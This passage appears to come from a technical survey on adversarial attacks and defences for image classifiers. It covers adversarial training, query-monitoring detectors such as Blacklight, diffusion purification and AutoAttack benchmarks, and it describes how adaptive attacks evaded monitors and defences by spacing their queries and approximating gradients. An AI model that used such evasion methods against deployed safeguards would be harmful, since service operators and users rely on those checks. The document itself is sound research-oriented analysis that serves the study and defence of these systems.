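Later results have made data and computation harder to separate, because researchers used computation to get more robustness from the same real data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) added generated images to the original CIFAR-10 training set, which raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 8.96 points, to 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used better image generators to pass 70%, again without outside images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, compared with just over 10²¹ for their own largest training run.

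These gains all came from computation during training, whereas the classifier in Tramèr's proof does its extra computation after the input arrives. Image defences that work this way have a poor record. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks frequently break defences that run an optimisation on each input.

Such defences look better in theory. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) describes a checker that looks for adversarial examples around each input before accepting the label, much like the detector in Tramèr's converse. The checker has to solve a problem in NP, but an attacker who wants to defeat it beyond its intended radius has to solve one from a class that computer scientists believe is harder. This comparison concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attacks on ordinary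 photographs would be difficult.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task and proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who keeps computing after seeing the attacker's input can succeed at it, while no fixed model with the same training budget can. However, they designed the task for the proof, and unlike image classification, it allows many correct answers to each question.

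Experiments on language models that reason before they answer also provide evidence. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks on many tasks succeeded less often when the model reasoned for longer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the same in smaller, openly available models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), but the effect reversed when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning. Tramèr's premise therefore does not hold in general, but it remains reasonable for image classifiers, because nobody has yet beaten adversarial training by a wide margin using a slow search at inference time.

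### Classifiers that may abstain

Before the converse was proved, *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) tested the idea behind it, a classifier that abstains on inputs within a fixed distance of its decision boundary. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proved that abstaining classifiers must trade performance on ordinary inputs against robustness, no matter how they select the inputs to reject.

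Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that Tramèr's definition of success never counts the rejection of an altered picture as an error. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over. One detector for handwritten digits had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of the digits, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

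They therefore count rejection as an error for changes up to αε, where α is a number between 0 and 1, and allow it only for larger changes. For two classes, they proved that a classifier robust at the distance

$$\varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

yields a detector that meets this stricter standard at ε, if the detector rejects everything within δε of the boundary. With α = 0 and δ = ½, this is Tramèr's converse, and the classifier needs to be robust only at ε/2. If the detector must answer correctly for all changes up to ε/2, then α = ½, the best choice of δ is ¼, and the classifier needs to be robust at ¾ε. The advantage of being able to reject thus shrinks as rejection becomes less acceptable. Chen and colleagues also proved that no better general bound is possible.

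Their practical version replaces the exhaustive search with ten gradient steps and rejects the input if the label changes. For CIFAR-10, they searched only within 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels, which kept the rejection rate for correctly classified, unaltered pictures at about 5%. The converse would require searching within four brightness levels to cover attacks at 8/255.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector with several adaptive attacks, including one that looked for pictures on which the network was confidently wrong both at the picture and at the end of the detector's search. At 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was 57.1%, compared with 50.0% when a network trained in the same way rejected low-confidence inputs. At 16/255, robust accuracy with detection fell to 21.9%. By Tramèr's theorem, 57.1% at 8/255 implies that there is a slow classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy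 at 4/255, well below the 79% that ordinary classifiers had already reached.

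## Defences that inspect inputs while a model is running

Tramèr's theorem covers detectors that examine one input at a time. An online service can also compare each input with earlier ones to detect an attacker's search before it succeeds. Two other kinds of run-time defence work on single inputs, one by looking for unusual responses inside a model and the other by trying to clean the picture before it reaches the classifier.

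### Looking for repeated queries

Black-box attackers usually submit many slightly different versions of one picture. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. Their system, also called Blacklight, stores a short fingerprint of every query and rejects any query whose fingerprint closely matches a stored one.

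To make a fingerprint, Blacklight first rounds each pixel value into a band 50 brightness levels wide, which hides most small changes. It then takes every run of 20 consecutive values (a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 of them). A hash function combines each run with a secret value and turns it into a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly reverse. Blacklight keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the fingerprint, and flags two pictures if their fingerprints share more than 25 hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't tell which runs will end up in the fingerprint.

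Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five black-box attacks on four image datasets, allowing up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and no attack succeeded when the service rejected the flagged queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Switching accounts doesn't help the attacker because Blacklight keeps one store for all users. If the service clears the store once a day, an attacker who waits for each clearing before continuing would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

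A rough calculation shows that the fingerprint is weak when queries differ by several brightness levels. Suppose every number changes by one level between two queries, and brightness values are spread evenly over the bands. Each number then has a 2% chance of changing band, so a run of 20 stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The two fingerprints share about 33 hashes, and Blacklight flags the query. If every number changes by five levels, the probability falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the fingerprints share only about six hashes. Five levels is well within the attack budget of nearly 13 levels in these tests. The attacker therefore needs queries far enough apart to escape detection but close enough to reveal how the model behaves.

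Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used rejections to find this spacing. Their method sends trial queries, adjusts the size of the random changes until the service accepts enough queries, and draws a new query whenever the service rejects one. They added it to six existing attacks that had never succeeded against Blacklight without it. The table gives the success rate of each adapted attack on 100 pictures, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

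| Attack | Output the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label only | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label only | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label only | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 at the prices of commercial services. Stricter settings for Blacklight slowed the attacks but did not stop them.

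### Adding a test for trends

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed a system that checks for similar queries and for trends in the model's outputs. Its similarity check resembles Blacklight's but uses bands 80 levels wide and some random rounding. Once the system has collected at least 15 similar queries, it tracks the probability that the model gives to the class predicted for the first one. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expected no such drift in stills from a security camera, which are also similar to one another.

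To test this, they hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, averaged over five attacks, their system found almost all the attack queries and Blacklight found 91%. Harmless pictures made up 6% of the queries their system flagged, compared with 42% for Blacklight. The camera stills caused most of Blacklight's false alarms.

Lee and colleagues also ran two of the adapted attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary, on 20 pictures from each collection, with a limit of 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded against the new system, but against Blacklight they succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet pictures.

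This is weak evidence that the new system resists informed attackers. The same two attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98% against it, so the later versions of the attacks were probably weaker. Lee and colleagues also aimed the attacks only at the similarity check. Their system raises an alarm only if it finds both similarity and a trend, so an attacker needs to defeat just one of the two checks, perhaps by sending queries in an order that hides the trend.

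### Attackers who need few queries or none

An attacker who has a copy of the model, or a substitute network, can run the whole search on their own computer and submit only the finished picture. The monitor then has no repeated queries to find, because the picture resembles nothing in the service's store. Li and colleagues leave substitute attacks to other defences, such as adversarial training.

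Attacks that use very few queries are also hard to catch. Li and colleagues simulated projected gradient descent on the assumption that the attacker could get perfect gradients from the service. The attack needed about three queries on average, and Blacklight missed 19% of the attacks. Without that assumption, Feng and colleagues got the Square attack past Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 25% of ImageNet pictures by randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query. Successful attacks took two queries on average. Lee and colleagues' system reacts more slowly, taking about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack.

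### Reading a model's responses

A detector that examines the model's response to each picture doesn't depend on repeated queries. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes one for models like CLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. An attack that makes a picture match the word "frog" more closely may also change how well it matches unrelated phrases. The detector therefore compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It condenses the results into 43 numbers, some of which record how the matches change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, uses these numbers to flag suspected attacks.

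On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 92.85% of projected gradient descent attacks while flagging 5% of clean pictures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report most other results as an AUC, the probability that a random attacked picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Across CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC was between 91% and almost 100% for attacks of the kind used in training, and at least 90% for other kinds.

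These attacks targeted only the classifier, and some were easy to detect. With one CLIP model on Tiny-ImageNet, a simple check of the model's confidence detected four of the five attacks better than the new detector did. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested three kinds of attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector. The detector's average AUC was then 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, compared with 99.5% and 98.6% in a slightly different set-up where the same kinds of attack targeted only the classifier.

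A detector with an AUC of 79% can miss most attacks, as the same researchers' next detector shows. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), published in November, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. The training procedure searches for pictures that fool both networks and produce internal activity similar to the wrong class's "signature", the activity typical of real pictures from that class. The verifier then learns to label these pictures correctly. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

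All the attacks in the main evaluation targeted both networks. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the verifier caught.

| Pictures | ℓ∞ budget 8/255, 5% false alarms | ℓ∞ budget 8/255, 1% false alarms | ℓ2 budget 3, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 29.0% | 62.0% |

The AUC for the first figure in the table was 79.1%. Even so, the verifier did much better than four older kinds of detector, which direct attacks evaded 97% to 100% of the time.

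The verifier did poorly on ℓ2 attacks partly because it was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and partly because the ℓ2 attacks were larger. For pictures of 3,072 numbers, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so an attack of length 3 is much larger than any in the verifier's training. A full-size STL-10 picture has 27,648 numbers, and the same budget allows a length of up to 5.2. An ℓ2 attack of length 3 is comparatively small for these pictures, and the verifier caught more such attacks.

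The signatures contributed little to security. Removing them reduced the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that evaded the verifier from 57% to 51%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean pictures. When the verifier was not trained on attacks, 99.8% of them evaded it. The protection therefore comes from adversarial training, applied to a second network.

This protection is also modest compared with that of robust classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier is 93% accurate, and 57% of successful attacks pass the verifier, so the system protects only about 40% of pictures. Chen and colleagues' detector protected 57.1% at the same budget. The best adversarially trained classifier reaches 75.28% without rejecting any pictures, though it uses a much larger network.

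Detectors that read a classifier's internal activity also need to be adapted or retrained when the classifier is replaced, because the new network represents images differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a way to adapt an old detector to a new network. This generally worked better than training a new detector, except when very little data was available.

### Cleaning the picture first

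Purification is meant to remove the perturbation so the service can still answer. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. DiffPure adds some noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it. The noise should drown out the perturbation while leaving the main content visible. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content the classifier needs.

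The original tests of DiffPure covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of faces. It did much better than earlier purifiers and adversarially trained networks, even against attacks meant to be adaptive. But a strong attack needs the gradient through the whole cleaning process, which can take several hundred steps, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. The tests saved memory with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to obtain the gradient. This method is exact in theory but introduces numerical errors in practice. According to *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), later experiments showed that the adjoint method tends to overestimate robustness.

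Another shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier left the picture unchanged. This works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures considerably, so the approximate gradient points in the wrong direction. The cleaning is also random, so the attacker has to average gradients over many runs.

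*DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed to overcome these obstacles, and it succeeded against diffusion purifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that used full gradients and measured robust accuracy at about 46.84%.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of gradient matters. With a budget of 8/255, an attack using approximate gradients left a diffusion purifier at 69% accuracy, about the same as adding random noise. Under a second, 100-step attack, only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step. That attack took two days on two data-centre GPUs.

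The 14.1% is a harsh measure, because the purifier's randomness alone can produce a wrong answer. If each run had an independent 2% chance of error, only 13% of pictures would get the right answer in all 100 runs, even without an attack. The figure is relevant when an attacker can keep trying until one answer is wrong, but it is less informative about a single attempt.

Exact gradients have since become easier to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute them without memory use growing with the number of cleaning steps. *NADD* (2026) proposes a newer purifier but still relies on approximate gradients where exact ones were impractical to compute. The robustness of such purifiers remains unproved until someone tests them with exact gradients. Denoising can also be part of a certificate, whose guarantee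 doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary inputs. If ten of a million inputs are attacks, it catches nine or ten of them and raises about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 2,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 clean test images with no false alarms, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

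At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the response-profile detector and the verifier would each raise about 50,000 false alarms per million inputs. At 1%, the verifier would still raise 10,000, and on CIFAR-10 it would catch only about two in ten informed attacks.

Query monitors have an advantage here because a single attack usually involves hundreds or thousands of queries. Ten attacks of 1,500 queries each add 15,000 queries to the stream, and a monitor that flags only a tenth of them will still almost certainly detect every attack. Blacklight's false-alarm rate is less than 0.1%, so it would wrongly reject fewer than 1,000 queries per million. But that rate applies to collections of unrelated pictures. When Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of camera stills, it flagged 96 with its ImageNet settings and all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings.

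Testing inputs in batches doesn't solve the problem either. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares recent inputs with a store of clean ones by how widely the network's internal responses vary and how those responses react to noise. It limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches. In batches of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, it raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 pictures were attacked, but only 35% of the time when ten were. In an adaptive test, it caught 82% of batches of ten attacked pictures and almost all batches of 20. But if only ten in a million inputs are attacks, at most ten of the 20,000 batches contain an attack, and nearly all of those contain just one, while about 1,000 clean batches would raise an alarm.

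### How much time each defence adds

A defence runs in real time if it checks each input within the time the application allows. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, that is about 33 milliseconds per picture.

| Defence | Work for each input | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Compute a fingerprint and search the store | A few milliseconds with 100,000 stored fingerprints |
| System of Lee and colleagues | Similarity check and trend check | About 2 ms on CIFAR-10 and 5 ms on ImageNet, without a graphics processor |
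| Response profiles | Four runs of the image network | 29 ms, compared with 6 ms for a simple confidence check |
| Verifier | One run each of the classifier and the verifier | 0.36 ms on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 ms on STL-10 |
| DiffPure | Many runs of a diffusion model | Too slow for real-time tasks, according to its designers |

A query monitor needs a store that all the service's computers can search quickly. Blacklight's search time hardly grows with the number of fingerprints, and a million of them take up about 2 gigabytes. Query monitoring suits an online service but would not suit a self-driving car, whose camera produces near-duplicates all the time and whose attackers don't need to send it queries.

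The response-profile detector can just finish in the time between two camera pictures, but only on a data-centre processor. Without the three altered copies of each picture it takes 13 milliseconds, but a version without the features from those copies caught 86.55% of attacks on CIFAR-10 instead of 92.85%. The verifier needs only enough computing power to run a second network of the same size. A purifier like DiffPure would need far fewer cleaning steps to keep up with the camera, because its running time is proportional to the number of steps.

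A service could save time by running a slow defence only on inputs that a fast detector flags. If the detector flags 2% of inputs and the slow defence takes 100 forward passes, the defence adds an average of two passes per input. Each flagged input still takes all 100 extra passes, however, and an attack that evades the fast detector never reaches the slow defence.

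## Adversarial training and its measured limits

Adversarial training builds the defence into the network's weights, so the deployed model doesn't need to inspect or clean its inputs. It has withstood attacks for longer than any other data-driven defence, and researchers use it as the baseline for most new ones.

### Training against the worst change

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on pictures altered by a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, such networks learn to handle the few changes that one step can produce and still fail against attacks with several steps. They therefore stated the goal of training as a single problem:

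$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average over the pictures x and their labels y. If the worst loss for a picture is low enough, no allowed change can fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training estimates it with projected gradient descent, and a low estimate does not give the same guarantee.

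For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight brightness levels and seven attack steps of two levels each. Suppose one of a picture's 3,072 numbers is 100. The program first moves it to a random value within the budget, say 97, and then computes at each step whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. If raising it always does, the number reaches 107 after five steps. The sixth step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. The program changes the other 3,071 numbers at the same time, each in its own direction. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture with the original label. Each time the picture reappears in training, the program computes a new attack because the weights have changed.

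This adjustment might not reduce the worst loss, because changing the weights could make a different δ the worst one. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem removes this concern by showing that the gradient of the worst loss can be found by differentiating the loss at the worst δ while holding that δ fixed. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks are not perfectly smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

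Nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes this added computation as an obstacle to training on larger datasets. The trained network no longer needs the attack program and classifies a picture in one forward pass.

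That forward pass may still be slower than an ordinary network's, because robust networks need to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against strong attacks gave every picture the same label. Engineers can recover some speed by using a smaller network and training it more. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

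### How the rivals failed

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist fully informed attackers, but none had a proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and succeeded against the other 45% of the time.

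Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each brightness value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of the digits, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. A CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack. Another attack replaced the abrupt steps with smooth ramps, only for calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

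The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the level of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one. In the original results, images made to fool a different network had already reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker with full knowledge of the target network should always do at least as well as one without it.

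Mądry and colleagues' network was one of the two that did not hide their gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks. The other used a variant of adversarial training, and its reported accuracy was only 16% at half the perturbation budget, where the original method kept more than 70%. Adversarial training became the baseline because it was the only one of the nine defences whose high reported accuracy held up against the new attacks.

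### A standard test and a public ranking

Researchers still needed a test that didn't depend on each designer's skill at attacking their own work. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They first repaired two weaknesses in projected gradient descent, including its fixed step size, which they replaced with a rule that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

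The other weakness was the usual loss function. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which changes no prediction. Croce and Hein's alternative loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

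where the z's are the class scores, y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the three highest scores are 12, 9 and 6 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the attack still works. Against one defence from 2020, the improved search left 89.48% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified with the usual loss and none with a version of the new one.

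AutoAttack runs the improved search with both losses and adds two different kinds of attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Square Attack tries random changes to the picture and uses no gradients, so hiding the gradients doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published networks without adjusting them to any defence. In all but one case, the accuracy they measured under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

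They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still says that researchers widely consider it the most reliable test. Croce and colleagues made it the standard for their ranking but invited others to submit attacks adapted to particular defences. The ranking therefore has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any accepted attack.

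### Seven years of progress on CIFAR-10

The table follows the leading results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, all measured with AutoAttack.

| Year | Main features | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original adversarial training | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Additional training data | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A network with 267 million parameters | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Generated training pictures | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better generated pictures | 70.69% |
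| 2023 | A modified network design | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Network and dataset sizes chosen by scaling laws | 73.71% |

The first two figures are from Croce and Hein, and the next two are from *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests. The rest are from Bartoldson and colleagues. The gain was 15 points over the first two years and 14 over the next five.

The baseline accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues' network was 56.1% accurate against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against 20. AutoAttack later reduced its accuracy to 44.04%. This last drop is small, which supports the original claim that projected gradient descent finds most of the weak points of a network trained this way.

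On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Croce and Hein in 2020 measured 27.6% accuracy under attack for a network that classified 63.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. According to Bunzel's survey of July 2026, the highest AutoAttack score in the ranking is now 62.12%, for a network with 78.80% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### The predicted plateau

To find out how far this progress could continue, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted formulas to the results, the simplest of which, for generated pictures as good as real ones, is

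$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked pictures, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The experiments determine the other five values. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which for CIFAR-10 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas made useful predictions within the range of the experiments. They implied that the record-holding network of early 2023, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59%. A larger training run then produced the record of 73.71%.

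The plateau is much less certain because it lies far outside that range. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 10³⁰ operations to match people corresponds to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Small errors in the fitted exponents could change this estimate greatly. The conclusion that scaling up current methods won't close the gap in practice doesn't depend on the plateau's exact height.

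### Attacked pictures that also fool people

A limit below 100% makes sense if some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

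On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 pictures correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled all 7,371 pictures that the network got right correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it seems. Three researchers are a very small sample, and some of the pictures were already hard, since the network had misclassified 632 of them before any attack. The human figure also depends on which network the attack targeted. Earlier experiments had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, probably because a robust network changes its answer only when the visible content changes. Attacks on future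 networks could therefore produce a different set of invalid pictures. Because the attacks targeted the network, the 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them.

The study does undermine a basic assumption of the benchmark. Researchers chose a budget of 8/255 because they considered it too small to change an image's true label, but changes of that size sometimes do alter the label of a 32-by-32-pixel image, so part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% comes from a flaw in the test.

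### A record that has stood since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first again in June. MeanSparse, the add-on that blocks small variations inside a trained network, appeared for a time to beat it by raising the same network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. But blocking a variation also blocks its gradient. When an attacker replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, as in the attacks of 2018, accuracy fell to 73.10%.

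With the add-on, the network thus scored slightly below the 73.71% recorded without it. The same happened on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists 42.66% for the original network and, for the version with MeanSparse, 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack. The leading ImageNet score of 62.12% also comes from a network with MeanSparse, so it may be one or two percentage points too high.

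Robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a better attack could lower the 73.71% too. But that figure is more credible than the MeanSparse scores because plain adversarial training has no component that hides gradients, and years of attacks on such networks have lowered their scores by only a few points.

Wu, Song and colleagues reported an accuracy of 74.97% for a vision transformer. The ranking contains no network with that accuracy, so a slightly higher record may exist outside it. Bunzel notes that the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their work.

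### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate rose by a factor of 2.6. Papers on robust networks rarely report this comparison, so Bunzel collected it for 186 networks in *RobustBench*.

| Pictures and budget | Best ordinary network | Network with the highest AutoAttack score, unaltered pictures | Average loss compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design |
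|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary ones overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks have different designs and some were trained on enormous outside datasets. The last column removes the difference in design, but exact matches were available for only 90 of the 186 networks. That comparison may understate the loss, since many robust networks had additional or generated training images that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

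Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million pictures, ten of which are attacks. Training that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 7.9 points would add about 79,000 errors and stop at most ten attacks. That is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more damage than thousands of ordinary errors.

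Adversarial training also improves resistance to random changes. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks by 13 methods and measured how often random changes altered their answers. Networks trained against attacks usually resisted random changes better than networks trained specifically to resist them. Training for random changes didn't give the same advantage against attacks, which agrees with the earlier failures of training on noise.

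### What more training data buys

Much of the progress made by the record networks on CIFAR-10 came from using more images in adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked whether more data also helps networks without adversarial training. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible alterations such as coloured geometric masks, inserted objects, blur and changes of artistic style.

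The attacks' average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so each figure includes some of the other factor's effect. Under the fitted formula, the success rate falls from 36% with the smallest training dataset to 23% with the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger. Careful data selection also mattered, as DINOv2 models did slightly better than rivals trained on about 155 times as many images.

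None of these attacks used gradients or stayed within a fixed budget, so the figures don't apply to the attacks in *RobustBench* and are no reason to expect more ordinary data to help against them.

### Training for one norm and facing another

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the kinds of changes used in training, and gives partial protection at best against other kinds. *Obfuscated Gradients* warned that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness in other norms. It cited *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used an attack that limits the total size of all the changes instead of the size of the largest one.

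Suppose the decision boundary is flat and a CIFAR-10 image can withstand any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, but no more. If the network's prediction depends equally on k of the image's 3,072 values, the shortest change that reaches the boundary alters each of those k values by 0.031, so its ℓ2 length is 0.031 × √k. This is 1.74 if the prediction depends on all the values but only 0.031 if it depends on one. An attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 succeeds whenever k is below about 254. Two networks with identical ℓ∞ scores can therefore have very different ℓ2 scores.

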